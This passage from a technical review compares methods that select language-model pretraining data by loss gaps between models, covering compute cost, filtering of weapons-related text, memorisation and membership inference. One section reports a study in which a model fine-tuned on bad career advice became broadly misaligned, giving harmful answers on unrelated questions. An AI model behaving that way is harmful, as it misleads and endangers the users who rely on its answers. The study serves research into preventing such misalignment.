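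Lei and colleagues acknowledge that an example may be corrupted, too hard or trivial when the strong and the weak model both rank it low, but their method discards it in every case. Selecting such examples gave the worst results of their four strategies, so the group is bad on average, but it may still contain useful examples.

Tests of noise removal usually use text that is worthless by construction. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) mixed 5% random junk into a clean collection and scored a sample with an 8-billion-parameter model. Ranking by perplexity put the junk above all of the clean text, while the paper's score, CAP, ranked it below 99.7% of the clean examples. CAP needs only one model. It estimates from the whole collection how large a second measurement usually is for text of a given difficulty, and gives a low score to text whose measurement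 is smaller than that. The result is impressive, but random junk is the easy case. A harder test would add text that is valuable but beyond the scoring model, and check whether selecting by the score keeps it.

Discarding text that neither scoring model can learn does no harm if the model in training can't learn it either. In the ScalingFilter experiments, the trained model had less than twice as many parameters as the larger scoring model, so there was probably little that only the trained model could learn. The risk of discarding learnable text would be much greater if the same GPT-2 pair were used to choose data for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. RHO-LOSS got good results from a weak reference model, but on the much easier task of labelling photos of clothes.

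Marion and colleagues give some evidence that a stronger scoring model is better. They filtered data by its perplexity under single models with 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The best model trained on data selected by the 52-billion-parameter model had 2.2% lower perplexity than the best one trained on data selected by the 124-million-parameter model. With scoring models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, they could also keep less data and get better results. They scored data by one model's loss, not the gap between two, so their results support using a strong reference model only indirectly.

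### Resemblance to the model in training

Small models are useful for scoring only if they respond to data in the same way as the large model that will train on it. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained several copies each of language models with 80 and 760 million parameters, every copy on a different mixture of data, and found that the losses of the small and large models were close to linearly related. A mixture that lowers the small model's loss will then usually lower the large model's too, and training the small model takes 85 times less computation. Both models had the same design, so the result doesn't show whether the relationship holds across model families.

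Li, Song and Wang (2026) do compare model families in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*. Their forecasting models learn from many kinds of measurements, such as weather and traffic records, and predict how a series will continue. The researchers scored each stretch of data by the loss of one finished forecasting model, kept the middle 80% of every source by score, and trained new models on the result. They used a single loss rather than a loss gap, but the same question applies of whether the scorer resembles the trained model.

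In a comparison of three model families, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and TimesFM, models of different sizes within a family ranked the data almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Agreement between families varied. TimesFM had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a Chronos-Bolt model but only 0.25 with a Moirai model.

The table shows the trained models' forecasting error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season. Lower is better, and 1 means no improvement on the simple forecast.

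| Data selected by | Chronos-Bolt Base in training | Moirai Base in training |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all data) | 0.796 | 1.017 |
| Random 80% | 0.799 | 1.022 |
| Smaller model of the same family | 0.777 to 0.786 | 1.003 |
| TimesFM | 0.786 | 1.022 |

Selecting data with a smaller model of the same family worked for both Chronos-Bolt and Moirai. Selecting it with TimesFM also worked for Chronos-Bolt, with which TimesFM largely agreed, but for Moirai it was no better than random selection and slightly worse than using all the data. These results fit the correlations, though they come from only two trained models. The Moirai models also forecast no better than the simple method, so small differences between them may not mean much.

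Li, Song and Wang think the families disagree because they learn from different loss functions, which treat uncertain stretches of data differently. This difference shouldn't affect ordinary language models, since nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token. Model design also had only a small effect in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments. Together, these points suggest that a language model's design matters less for selection than the data it has learned from. The mixed results of Rho-1 and Token Cleaning on Qwen models are consistent with that, since the Qwen models had learned different things than the Llama models had.

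Models in the same family agree closely on how they rank data, so a small model can stand in for a large one when a method uses a single loss. This agreement can be a problem for loss gaps, because if two models rank the data almost identically, subtracting one loss from the other may leave little except noise.

### Can the gap be too wide?

In theory, a stronger reference model is always better, because with a perfect one the gap equals everything the comparison model could still learn. According to the scaling law, the benefit should taper off. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the comparison model, replacing the 774-million-parameter reference model with a 7-billion-parameter one would raise the predicted average gap from 0.33 to 0.54, and an infinitely large one would raise it only to 0.72. Shrinking the comparison model instead would take less compute. With 14 million parameters,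 its predicted gap to the 774-million-parameter model is about 1.1, if the law still holds for such small models.

The comparison model can be too weak, at least for generating text. When *Contrastive Decoding* used a comparison model that predicts each word from only the two before it, its output scored a poor 0.73 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing. The paper attributes this to the crude model making different mistakes from the stronger one. Data selection could have a similar problem. A very weak comparison model does badly on all connected prose, so the loss gap would mostly separate prose from junk, which simpler filters can already do.

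If the two models are too different, the stronger one may know things that the model in training can't learn, or may have memorised more of the candidate pool. For example, Gu and colleagues' smallest student learned more from data selected by a mid-sized teacher than from data selected by a larger one. However, PreSelect chose good data for a one-billion-parameter model using only models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It uses only the order of its models' losses, which probably makes it less sensitive to the size of the gaps.

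Pang and colleagues came closest to testing how different the models must be in fine-tuning when they used the much stronger Llama 3.1 Instruct as the reference model. This hurt the results on TyDiQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 84.0 and the original reference model scored 74.8, but the model trained on data selected with Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 76.4, against 77.5 with the original. The stronger reference model helped only on ARC-Challenge, by 0.7 points.

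Pang and colleagues suspect that the Instruct model's high scores come from kinds of questions that the candidate pool doesn't contain, so on text like the pool it may be no better than the weaker reference. They didn't test this. The Instruct model was also trained differently from the original and was much worse on TyDiQA to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether the gap in ability was too wide.

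A clean test would keep the smaller model and the training data fixed, increase the size of the larger model step by step, and train an identical new model on the data selected with each pair. ScalingFilter's three pairs come closest to this. The pair with the widest gap worked best, so the most useful gap may be wider than any Li and colleagues tried.

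## Does selecting by loss gap produce a better model?

Selecting by loss gap can produce a better model when the candidate pool differs from the target data and the selection corrects the difference. When the pool and the target are the same kind of text, selection can in theory do little more than speed up learning, and in the most direct experiment on language models, Rho-1 did worse than random selection.

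### Advancement and acceleration

Wang and colleagues, in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two kinds of gain. Advancement means that the model trained on selected data ends with a lower target loss than the model trained on everything, however much data both get. Acceleration means that it reaches the same loss with less data. Suppose training on everything brings the target loss to 2.1 after 30 billion tokens and eventually to 2.0. If training on selected data reaches 2.1 after 10 billion tokens and also ends at 2.0, the gain is acceleration. If it ends at 1.8, the gain includes advancement.

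Most experiments on loss gaps use a single training budget, at which faster training and a better final model look identical. Telling them apart requires increasing the budget to see whether the lead shrinks. Even the speedup is hard to measure, because, as Kaddour and colleagues point out, a model usually reaches its best performance only once the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Comparing a finished model with a baseline that is halfway through its schedule therefore exaggerates the speedup.

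A developer with a fixed budget gets a better model either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who expects a gain from a small experiment to hold in a run a thousand times larger.

### Why a higher final level needs a gap

Training on the whole pool minimises the average loss over the pool. If the target data is the same kind of text, this also minimises the average loss over the target, so with enough data the unfiltered model reaches the lowest target loss its design allows. Selection can then at best match it. Wang and colleagues call a mismatch between pool and target a train-target gap. They argue that selection can improve the final model only if such a gap exists and the pool contains text that would narrow it. Even then, an improvement isn't guaranteed.

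They work through a simple case in which a model learns to separate points with a straight line. The line that labels the training points is at an angle to the line that labels the target points, so some training labels are wrong for the target. With all the data, the model learns the training line. If the angle is 36 degrees, it gets 20% of target points wrong. If a filter throws out the points on which the two lines disagree, the model settles on the line halfway between them, and the error drops to 10%. More data doesn't remove this advantage. If the angle is zero, no filter beats using everything. (The filter in this example knows which labels conflict with the target, which no real filter does.)

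The argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and the second assumption can matter. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) mixed normal text with text whose tokens they had scrambled. With perfect training, a model trained on this mixture would always predict it best. In their experiments, models trained on cleaner text predicted the mixture better, because clean text is easier to learn from. So removing real noise can help even when the target contains the same noise, at least in runs of ordinary length.

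### Measuring the gap with a loss difference

Wang and colleagues propose a test, the Δ-diagnostic, that needs only one training run on the unselected pool. If the pool matches the target, the trained model should fit the target about as well as it fits its own training data. But some text is easier to predict for any model, so they subtract the same difference under a second model that hasn't trained on the pool. In their selection experiment, the second model is the base model before the run, and the formula simplifies to

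Δ = | fall in loss on the training data − fall in loss on the target data |

Each fall is an average loss gap between the base model and the trained one, so Δ is a difference between two loss gaps.

Their results show why the correction matters. The pool was OpenWebMath, and one target was a set of curated mathematics questions and answers. After training on the pool, the model's loss was 1.70 on new OpenWebMath text and 1.14 on the curated target, a difference of 0.56 in the wrong direction, mostly because the curated text is easier to predict. Compared with the base model, the loss fell by 0.27 on OpenWebMath and 0.12 on the curated text. The difference of 0.15 is close to the Δ of 0.158 that Wang and colleagues measured halfway through the run. When the target was OpenWebMath itself, Δ was 0.016.

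Wang and colleagues treat Δ as meaningful if it is more than three standard deviations above its value in matched runs with different random seeds. The curated target was about 140 standard deviations above, mostly because changing the seed barely changes Δ. In separate experiments, the value of Δ with no gap drifted between 0.003 and 0.076 during training, while repeated runs differed by only 0.001 to 0.003 at any one point. A threshold set at one stage of training therefore can't be used at another. Wang and colleagues also grant that a Δ near zero doesn't prove there is no gap, since two quite different kinds of text can have similar losses.

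### The paired experiment

To test the theory, they changed only the target and kept the pool, the model and the selection methods fixed. The pool was 5 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, and the model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Each method kept 60% of the tokens. One target was a held-out sample of 0.3 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, and the other was a blend of MetaMath and Mammoth, two curated collections of mathematics problems with solutions. They averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks and, as in all their experiments, over five runs.

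| Selection | Accuracy, target like the pool | Target loss | Accuracy, curated target | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 12.40 | 1.97 | 12.40 | 1.26 |
| All 5 billion tokens | 17.21 | 1.70 | 17.21 | 1.14 |
| Random 60% | 16.38 | 1.73 | 16.38 | 1.13 |
| Token Cleaning | 14.30 | 1.79 | 14.30 | 1.22 |
| Rho-1 | 14.49 | 1.78 | 27.06 | 0.59 |
| BLADE | 17.54 | 1.73 | 31.31 | 0.45 |

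With the matched target, using all the data gave the lowest loss. BLADE's lead of 0.33 points in accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation between its own runs, which was 0.8. Rho-1 was almost two points worse than random selection, probably because random selection keeps the pool's mixture of text, which already matched the target, while Rho-1 shifts the mixture away from it. Two other methods, which pick examples without any target data, also did worse than random selection, at 14.94 and 14.71.

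With the curated target, Rho-1 halved the target loss and added almost ten points of accuracy, while BLADE added fourteen. Wang and colleagues also blended the two targets in different proportions and ran BLADE on each blend. BLADE's gain rose steadily with Δ, but not linearly. At a Δ of 0.069, less than half the maximum, BLADE gained 10.4 points.

The experiment is good evidence that these methods need a gap to exploit. It leaves several other things open.

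- It has only one budget, and a constant learning rate, so it can't show that the gain is advancement. The gain might shrink with a hundred times more data.
- No model trained on the curated data directly, or on the pool and the curated data together. Anyone who can run Rho-1 already has the target sample, so this is the natural competitor. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the target questions erased the advantage of selection on the benchmarks.
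- The benchmarks are the same in both halves, and they resemble the curated target. Two of them even share their source questions with MetaMath. The low accuracies with the matched target therefore partly show that aiming at web pages doesn't teach word problems. The loss columns don't have this problem.
- Token Cleaning has identical accuracies in both halves because it got no target data. Its designers made it for cleaning the answers in fine-tuning examples, so its poor score here says little about its usual job.
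- Most of the same researchers designed BLADE, and they wrote their own versions of both BLADE and Rho-1.

The results extend to larger models. Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same test for the BLADE paper, and BLADE scored at least ten points higher than training on all tokens at every size up to 13 billion parameters. But the pool was 5 billion tokens each time, which is tiny for a 13-billion-parameter model.

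The best evidence about growing budgets comes from experiments that didn't select by loss gap. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on seven domains of text, such as Wikipedia and code, and compared equal shares of each domain with shares chosen by five optimisation methods. When the target also weighted the domains equally, one method led by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but by the end the best of the five had 19.66 and equal shares had 19.71. When the target was Common Crawl, which they had removed from the pool, equal shares ended at 49.19 and the five methods at 40.2 to 41.1, and the lead showed no sign of shrinking. The choice of shares can also matter when data is repeated. With only 300 million tokens to train on, the model saw the small domains many times and overfitted them, and the best method scored 26.02 against 28.60 for equal shares.

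### Filtering at large scale

The strongest evidence against filtering at scale comes from Mohri and colleagues, whose unfiltered sample of Common Crawl eventually beat all five filters, none of which used a loss gap. One filter kept pages in English, one kept pages without much repetition, and one kept pages with enough common English words. The other two were stricter combinations, and the strictest kept 2.1% of the text.

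This seems to contradict the idea that selection can help when the training data differs from the target data. Mohri and colleagues trained on raw web pages and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text, so there was a gap that the filters should have narrowed. Two differences between the studies probably explain the result.

First, Mohri and colleagues fix the size of the pool. A filter that keeps 2% of 670 million tokens leaves 14 million, and a large model soon overfits them. Wang and colleagues define the final level as the one reached when the amount of data grows without limit, so discarding most of it does no harm.

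The second is the size of the model. In the straight-line example, the model can learn only one line, so bad labels make it fit the good ones less well. A large language model can learn spam in one context and textbooks in another without either interfering with the other. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear networks, where extra tasks do no harm once the network has enough capacity. They argue that filtering still matters for text that gives wrong answers to the questions the model will face, such as pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France. They searched Common Crawl for pages on four subjects from MMLU and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or refuted the correct answers. Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one, so this kind of filter had little to fix.

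The larger the pool, the more computation it takes for training on unfiltered data to overtake training on filtered data. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook one of the strict filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating far beyond these small pools to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered data would overtake near 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs (5 × 10^26). They expect filtering to remain important when computation is the bottleneck, which by these estimates is still the case for everyone.

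Careful repetition of good data may also do better than their results suggest. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that, at the largest budget tested, repeating a better dataset beat training on a larger collection that contained it, with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters, which limits overfitting) adjusted to the number of repetitions. Like Mohri and colleagues' filters, that dataset wasn't based on a loss gap.

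### Loss gaps and classifiers

The main alternative to a loss gap is a classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to a sample of good text. Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as the most effective kind of filter in practice. DCLM-Baseline uses a fastText classifier, which works from word and phrase counts and needs very little compute. Its developers chose it after it did better than scores from language models, which take more compute. Those scores included perplexity under one model but not a loss gap between two.

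A perfect classifier would rank pages exactly as an ideal loss gap does, even though it uses no language-model loss. The classifier's score rises with the density ratio, which the loss gap between a model of the target and a model of the pool also estimates. So Nait Saada and colleagues' findings about classifiers probably apply to that kind of loss gap too.

Researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that classifiers had selected using five different samples of good text. As the selection became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. The loss on the good sample fell at first and then rose again for four of the five samples. For two of those four, strict selection gave a worse loss than no selection. Both measures improved together only when the good sample was ARC-Easy.

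For example, suppose 90% of the good sample is encyclopedia-style prose and 10% is exam questions, while the web pool is 10% such prose and 0.1% exam questions. The density ratio is then 9 for the prose and 100 for the exam questions. A filter that keeps the tenth of the pool with the highest ratios gets mostly prose. A filter that keeps only the top thousandth gets nothing but exam questions, because they are the most overrepresented in the good sample relative to the web, and a model trained on them will predict most of the good sample badly.

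Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one good sample by classifier score. As selection became stricter, the loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenth of the sample and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring part was also closer to the benchmark questions, which explains why accuracy went up. A later version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that training on the selected web text can beat training on the good sample, even when there is enough of it.

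In Rho-1 and BLADE, loss on the target data and accuracy improved together, but the curated target data closely resembled the benchmarks, as ARC-Easy did here. With a looser target, such as "good prose", selecting by loss gap might raise benchmark scores while making the model worse at predicting that prose.

Few experiments compare the two kinds of score directly. ScalingFilter beat a classifier by a small margin, and PreSelect beat DCLM's classifier by a larger one. Since PreSelect trains a fastText classifier on its own scores, its result is also evidence that the text used to train a classifier matters more than the type of classifier.

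### The cost of scoring

Scoring a pool takes one forward pass through each of the two models. By a common approximation, training costs six operations per parameter per token and a forward pass costs two, so

scoring cost / training cost = pool tokens × (size of small model + size of large model) / (3 × training tokens × size of trained model)

In the ScalingFilter experiment, two GPT-2 models with a combined 0.9 billion parameters scored a pool of 125 billion tokens. Each final model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens, so scoring took 1.15 times as much compute as training one final model. Selection would save compute only if a model trained on randomly selected data needed more than 54 billion tokens to reach the same accuracy.

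The balance improves quickly as the trained model gets larger, because scoring takes the same amount of compute. The table assumes the same pool and GPT-2 pair, but with the model training on all of the 70% that the filter keeps.

| Size of trained model | Scoring as a share of training cost | Training tokens that selection must save |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 33% | 29 billion |
| 7 billion | 6% | 5.3 billion |
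| 70 billion | 0.6% | 0.5 billion |

Stricter selection increases the compute needed for scoring relative to training, because less of the scored text is used for training. Scoring all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl with the GPT-2 pair would take about 4 × 10^23 operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the 3.8 trillion tokens that DCLM-Baseline keeps takes about 1.6 × 10^24, so scoring would add roughly a quarter to the training compute. A developer can avoid most of this scoring by removing obvious junk first, or by scoring a sample and training a lightweight classifier on the result, as PreSelect does. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* also notes that forward passes tolerate lower numerical precision than training does. Developers can also reuse one set of scores for many training runs.

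Methods that score during training can't reuse scores in this way. According to the BLADE paper's formula, Rho-1 should take only 7% more compute than ordinary training when it keeps 60% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues measured 28% to 37% more time, depending on the size of the model. The formula assumes that skipping 40% of the tokens saves 40% of the backward pass (the part of training that computes gradients). In practice this saves little, because the model still processes the skipped tokens. With a full backward pass, the formula gives 33% more, close to the measured increase. Training the reference model adds to this. Lin and colleagues' mathematics reference model processed 1.5 billion tokens in training, a tenth as many as the main model.

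The extra training time is worthwhile only when there is a gap to correct. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, Rho-1 took 29% longer than training on all tokens and scored 8.8 points higher. Training on all tokens had raised the base model's score by only 5.6 points, so spending the extra time on more of the same data would probably not have matched Rho-1's score. On TinyLlama, where there was no gap, Rho-1 took 2.3 times as long as training on a random 60% of the data, and it produced a worse model in the paired experiment with a matched target.

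## Can a loss gap find harmful or memorised data?

A loss gap can flag harmful text if the reference model has learned from harmful text. It can also flag memorised text if one model trained on the text many more times than the other, or memorised it much better. In both cases, a high gap is a reason to remove a document rather than keep it. In a comparison at Anthropic, however, two classifiers found harmful text better than a loss gap did. Memorised text is easy to detect when a model trained on it many times, but hard when it trained on it once.

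### The canary model

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) tried to keep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model by removing text about them before training. One of their scoring methods was a loss gap, an idea they credit to Mindermann and colleagues. The reference model is a "canary model" that specialises in harmful text, and the comparison model is the base model. If the canary model predicts a document much better than the base model does, the filter labels it harmful.

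They built one canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents. They built another without further training, by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model that hadn't learned to refuse requests, so that it would predict similar text better.

The rival methods included a fastText classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model prompted with a description of what counts as harmful. No labelled test documents existed, so Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them by answering harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect method. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet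 scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Both canary versions scored lower, even though they also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One plausible reason is that the small classifier learned from both harmful and harmless examples, while the canary learned only from harmful ones. A harmless chemistry page resembles the harmful documents far more than most of the web does, and the test contained many such pages. In an invented example, fine-tuning the canary lowers its loss by 0.5 on a harmful page and by 0.4 on a harmless chemistry page. Measured against the base model, the pages score 0.5 and 0.4, which are hard to separate. If the comparison model is instead fine-tuned on harmless chemistry, and its loss falls by 0.2 on the harmful page and 0.5 on the harmless one, the scores become 0.3 and −0.1. The cross-entropy difference relies on the same principle, that the comparison model should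 represent the data the filter must distinguish from the target.

### The filter that Anthropic chose

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small fine-tuned classifier. They also tested two additions to the classifier by training models on the filtered data. Searching for a list of harmful names brought no consistent benefit. Adding a second check by the prompted model, which had the highest F1 score, had the opposite of the intended effect, because the resulting model did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the small classifier on its own.

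They suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the F1 test. The same doubt applies to the canary's low rank. They didn't use the canary in the pretraining runs, so the only evidence for its rank comes from the synthetic documents.

With the chosen filter, a medium-sized model's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. That is encouraging, but the unfiltered model already did poorly on the WMDP questions, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a far more capable model.

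A later post, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A vetted biosecurity lab might need a model that the public shouldn't have. The post describes an alternative in which text on a dangerous subject updates only a dedicated group of neurons, which the developer can later delete. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly. If so, no score could solve the problem, however well it detected harmful documents.

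### Harmful passages in ordinary pages

A document's loss gap is an average over its tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on a long page's score. If 100 tokens of a 2,000-token page have a gap of 1.0 and the rest have a gap of zero, the page scores only 0.05.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing single tokens works better than removing whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They either left the medical tokens out of the model's updates or replaced them with a blank marker. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, token filtering was equivalent to cutting the computation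 by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. For the same damage to medical predictions, token filtering also did less harm to predictions of biology text.

Their token labels come from a trained classifier, not a loss gap. Rho-1 already computes a gap for every token, so a loss-gap version could use a canary as Rho-1's reference model and reverse the selection. It would probably need to average the gap over neighbouring tokens, since a word can be harmless in one sentence and part of a dangerous instruction in another.

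### Examples that make a model misbehave

The content of a training example can be more or less harmful than its effect on the model. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad career advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then used different rules to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained again, with 12 runs for each rule.

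| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

The WildGuard classifier scores how harmful an answer is. Every example here was harmful, so its scores were of little use for finding the ones that contributed most to misalignment. Influence functions did better because they compare each example's gradient with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering by its scores worked much better.

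A canary would probably have the same weakness as WildGuard, because it also measures what a text is like rather than how it affects a model. Forward-INF, which uses a loss gap to find leaked and mislabelled images, is closer to what this task needs. The choice of model would matter for it too, since Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. Even the best filter left the model badly misaligned after removing a fifth of the data.

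### Memorised text and model size

A larger model can predict a text much better than a smaller one because it has memorised it, as with the invented poem in the first section. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, used this to find memorised text. They had the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write 200,000 passages by each of three methods. They ranked the passages by several scores, picked 100 from the top 1,000 for each combination of method and score, and checked with web searches and OpenAI's help which ones came from the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 came from the training data.

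| Score | No prompt | No prompt, more random opening | Prompt taken from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the largest model | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the 345-million-parameter model | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with the 117-million-parameter model | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with a file compressor (zlib) | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Perplexity alone mostly found passages that repeated one phrase, the same false positives that weaken a single-model quality filter. Comparison with a smaller model removed these, and the smallest model worked better than the middle-sized one. The file compressor found the most memorised text, but much of it was common material such as news headlines and licences. The smaller models were better at finding rare material. The smallest found 13 random strings, while the compressor found one.

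Carlini and colleagues' score is nearly the same as the one ScalingFilter uses to choose which documents to keep. Both methods use the same smaller model, but ScalingFilter divides the two models' perplexities, while Carlini and colleagues divide the losses. A high ratio can therefore mean either good text or memorised text. The hit rates in the table don't carry over to a web crawl, because the largest GPT-2 generated all of these passages, and memorised text was far more common among them than it would be among ordinary pages.

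Carlini and colleagues also showed that larger models memorise more. One page in the training data listed Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest model could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, the middle-sized one half of those, and the smallest none. No model can store much of its training data this way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 774-million-parameter model could hold about 350 megabytes and a 124-million-parameter one about 56, while GPT-2's training text took up 40 gigabytes. A model presumably stores mostly text that is repeated many times in its training data.

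### How many repetitions it takes

Membership inference means working out whether a model trained on a particular text. The strongest methods compare the model's loss with that of a model that hasn't seen the text. Papers on the subject call this second model the "reference model", but it is the comparison model under the definition used so far, so "clean model" is a less confusing name.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, and swapped in documents of their own. The official run gave them an unusually good clean model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps. For each document they inserted, they held out a similar one, choosing between the two by coin flip.

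After the model trained on a document once, the document's loss had fallen only 0.022 per token more than its held-out partner's. The loss gap ranked seen documents above unseen ones with an AUC of 0.767, where 0.5 is chance. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it identified only 3.8% of the seen ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. Detecting that a whole collection was in the training data is much easier, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of doing so.

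For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect on loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test began to catch most papers somewhere between four and eight copies. At 0.023 per copy, a single copy would barely change the loss, but 32 copies would lower it by about 0.7, twice the average gap of 0.33 that the scaling law predicts for the GPT-2 pair in ScalingFilter. These figures are upper limits for a quality filter, because the gap between a large and a small model would include only the extra amount that the larger one memorised.

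In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using 128 clean and exposed models for each test, trained on random halves of a web collection. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw their data once, in the amount that scaling laws recommend for their size. In one model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues couldn't get the model to recite any of them with meaningful probability, so a detectable loss gap is weaker evidence of memorisation than recitation is.

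A loss gap also reflects a document's similarity to the training data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on some scientific papers lowered the loss on papers the model had never seen by 0.042, while seeing a paper itself lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. Membership inference has to correct for this effect, but a canary filter relies on it to flag harmful documents that the canary has never seen. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model, the same pair that a fine-tuned canary filter uses for the opposite purpose.

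### Keeping memorised text out of a quality filter

Deduplication helps in two places. Removing copies from the candidate pool limits the damage, because the finished model sees a selected poem once instead of a thousand times, but the poem keeps its high score. To lower the score, developers have to deduplicate the two scoring models' training data. They also have to look for repeated text within each document. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's training data, but the models still memorised strings repeated many times on a single page.

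The other safeguard is a reference model that hasn't trained on the documents it scores, as in the split-half version of RHO-LOSS. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to measure memorisation in fine-tuning, with one model trained on each half. Anything both halves teach improves both models' predictions and cancels out, leaving what is specific to one model's own records. *TRAP* then penalises the model during training when its lead over the other on any token becomes too large. This brought memorisation of personal details close to the level of an untrained model, with little reduction in usefulness.

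Splitting the data in half without deduplicating it first wouldn't protect a quality filter from memorised text. A famous poem would appear in both halves, so the reference model would still memorise it, and the poem's loss gap between that model and a smaller one would stay high.

The canary and other reference models fine-tuned on a small sample may also memorise that sample. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising after validation loss reached its lowest point, until the model had made about ten times as many passes through the data. Memorisation was worse with small datasets and high learning rates. A canary trained for too long would detect the harmful documents it was trained on but might miss new ones. Stopping at the lowest validation loss reduces memorisation, but some remained in their experiments.
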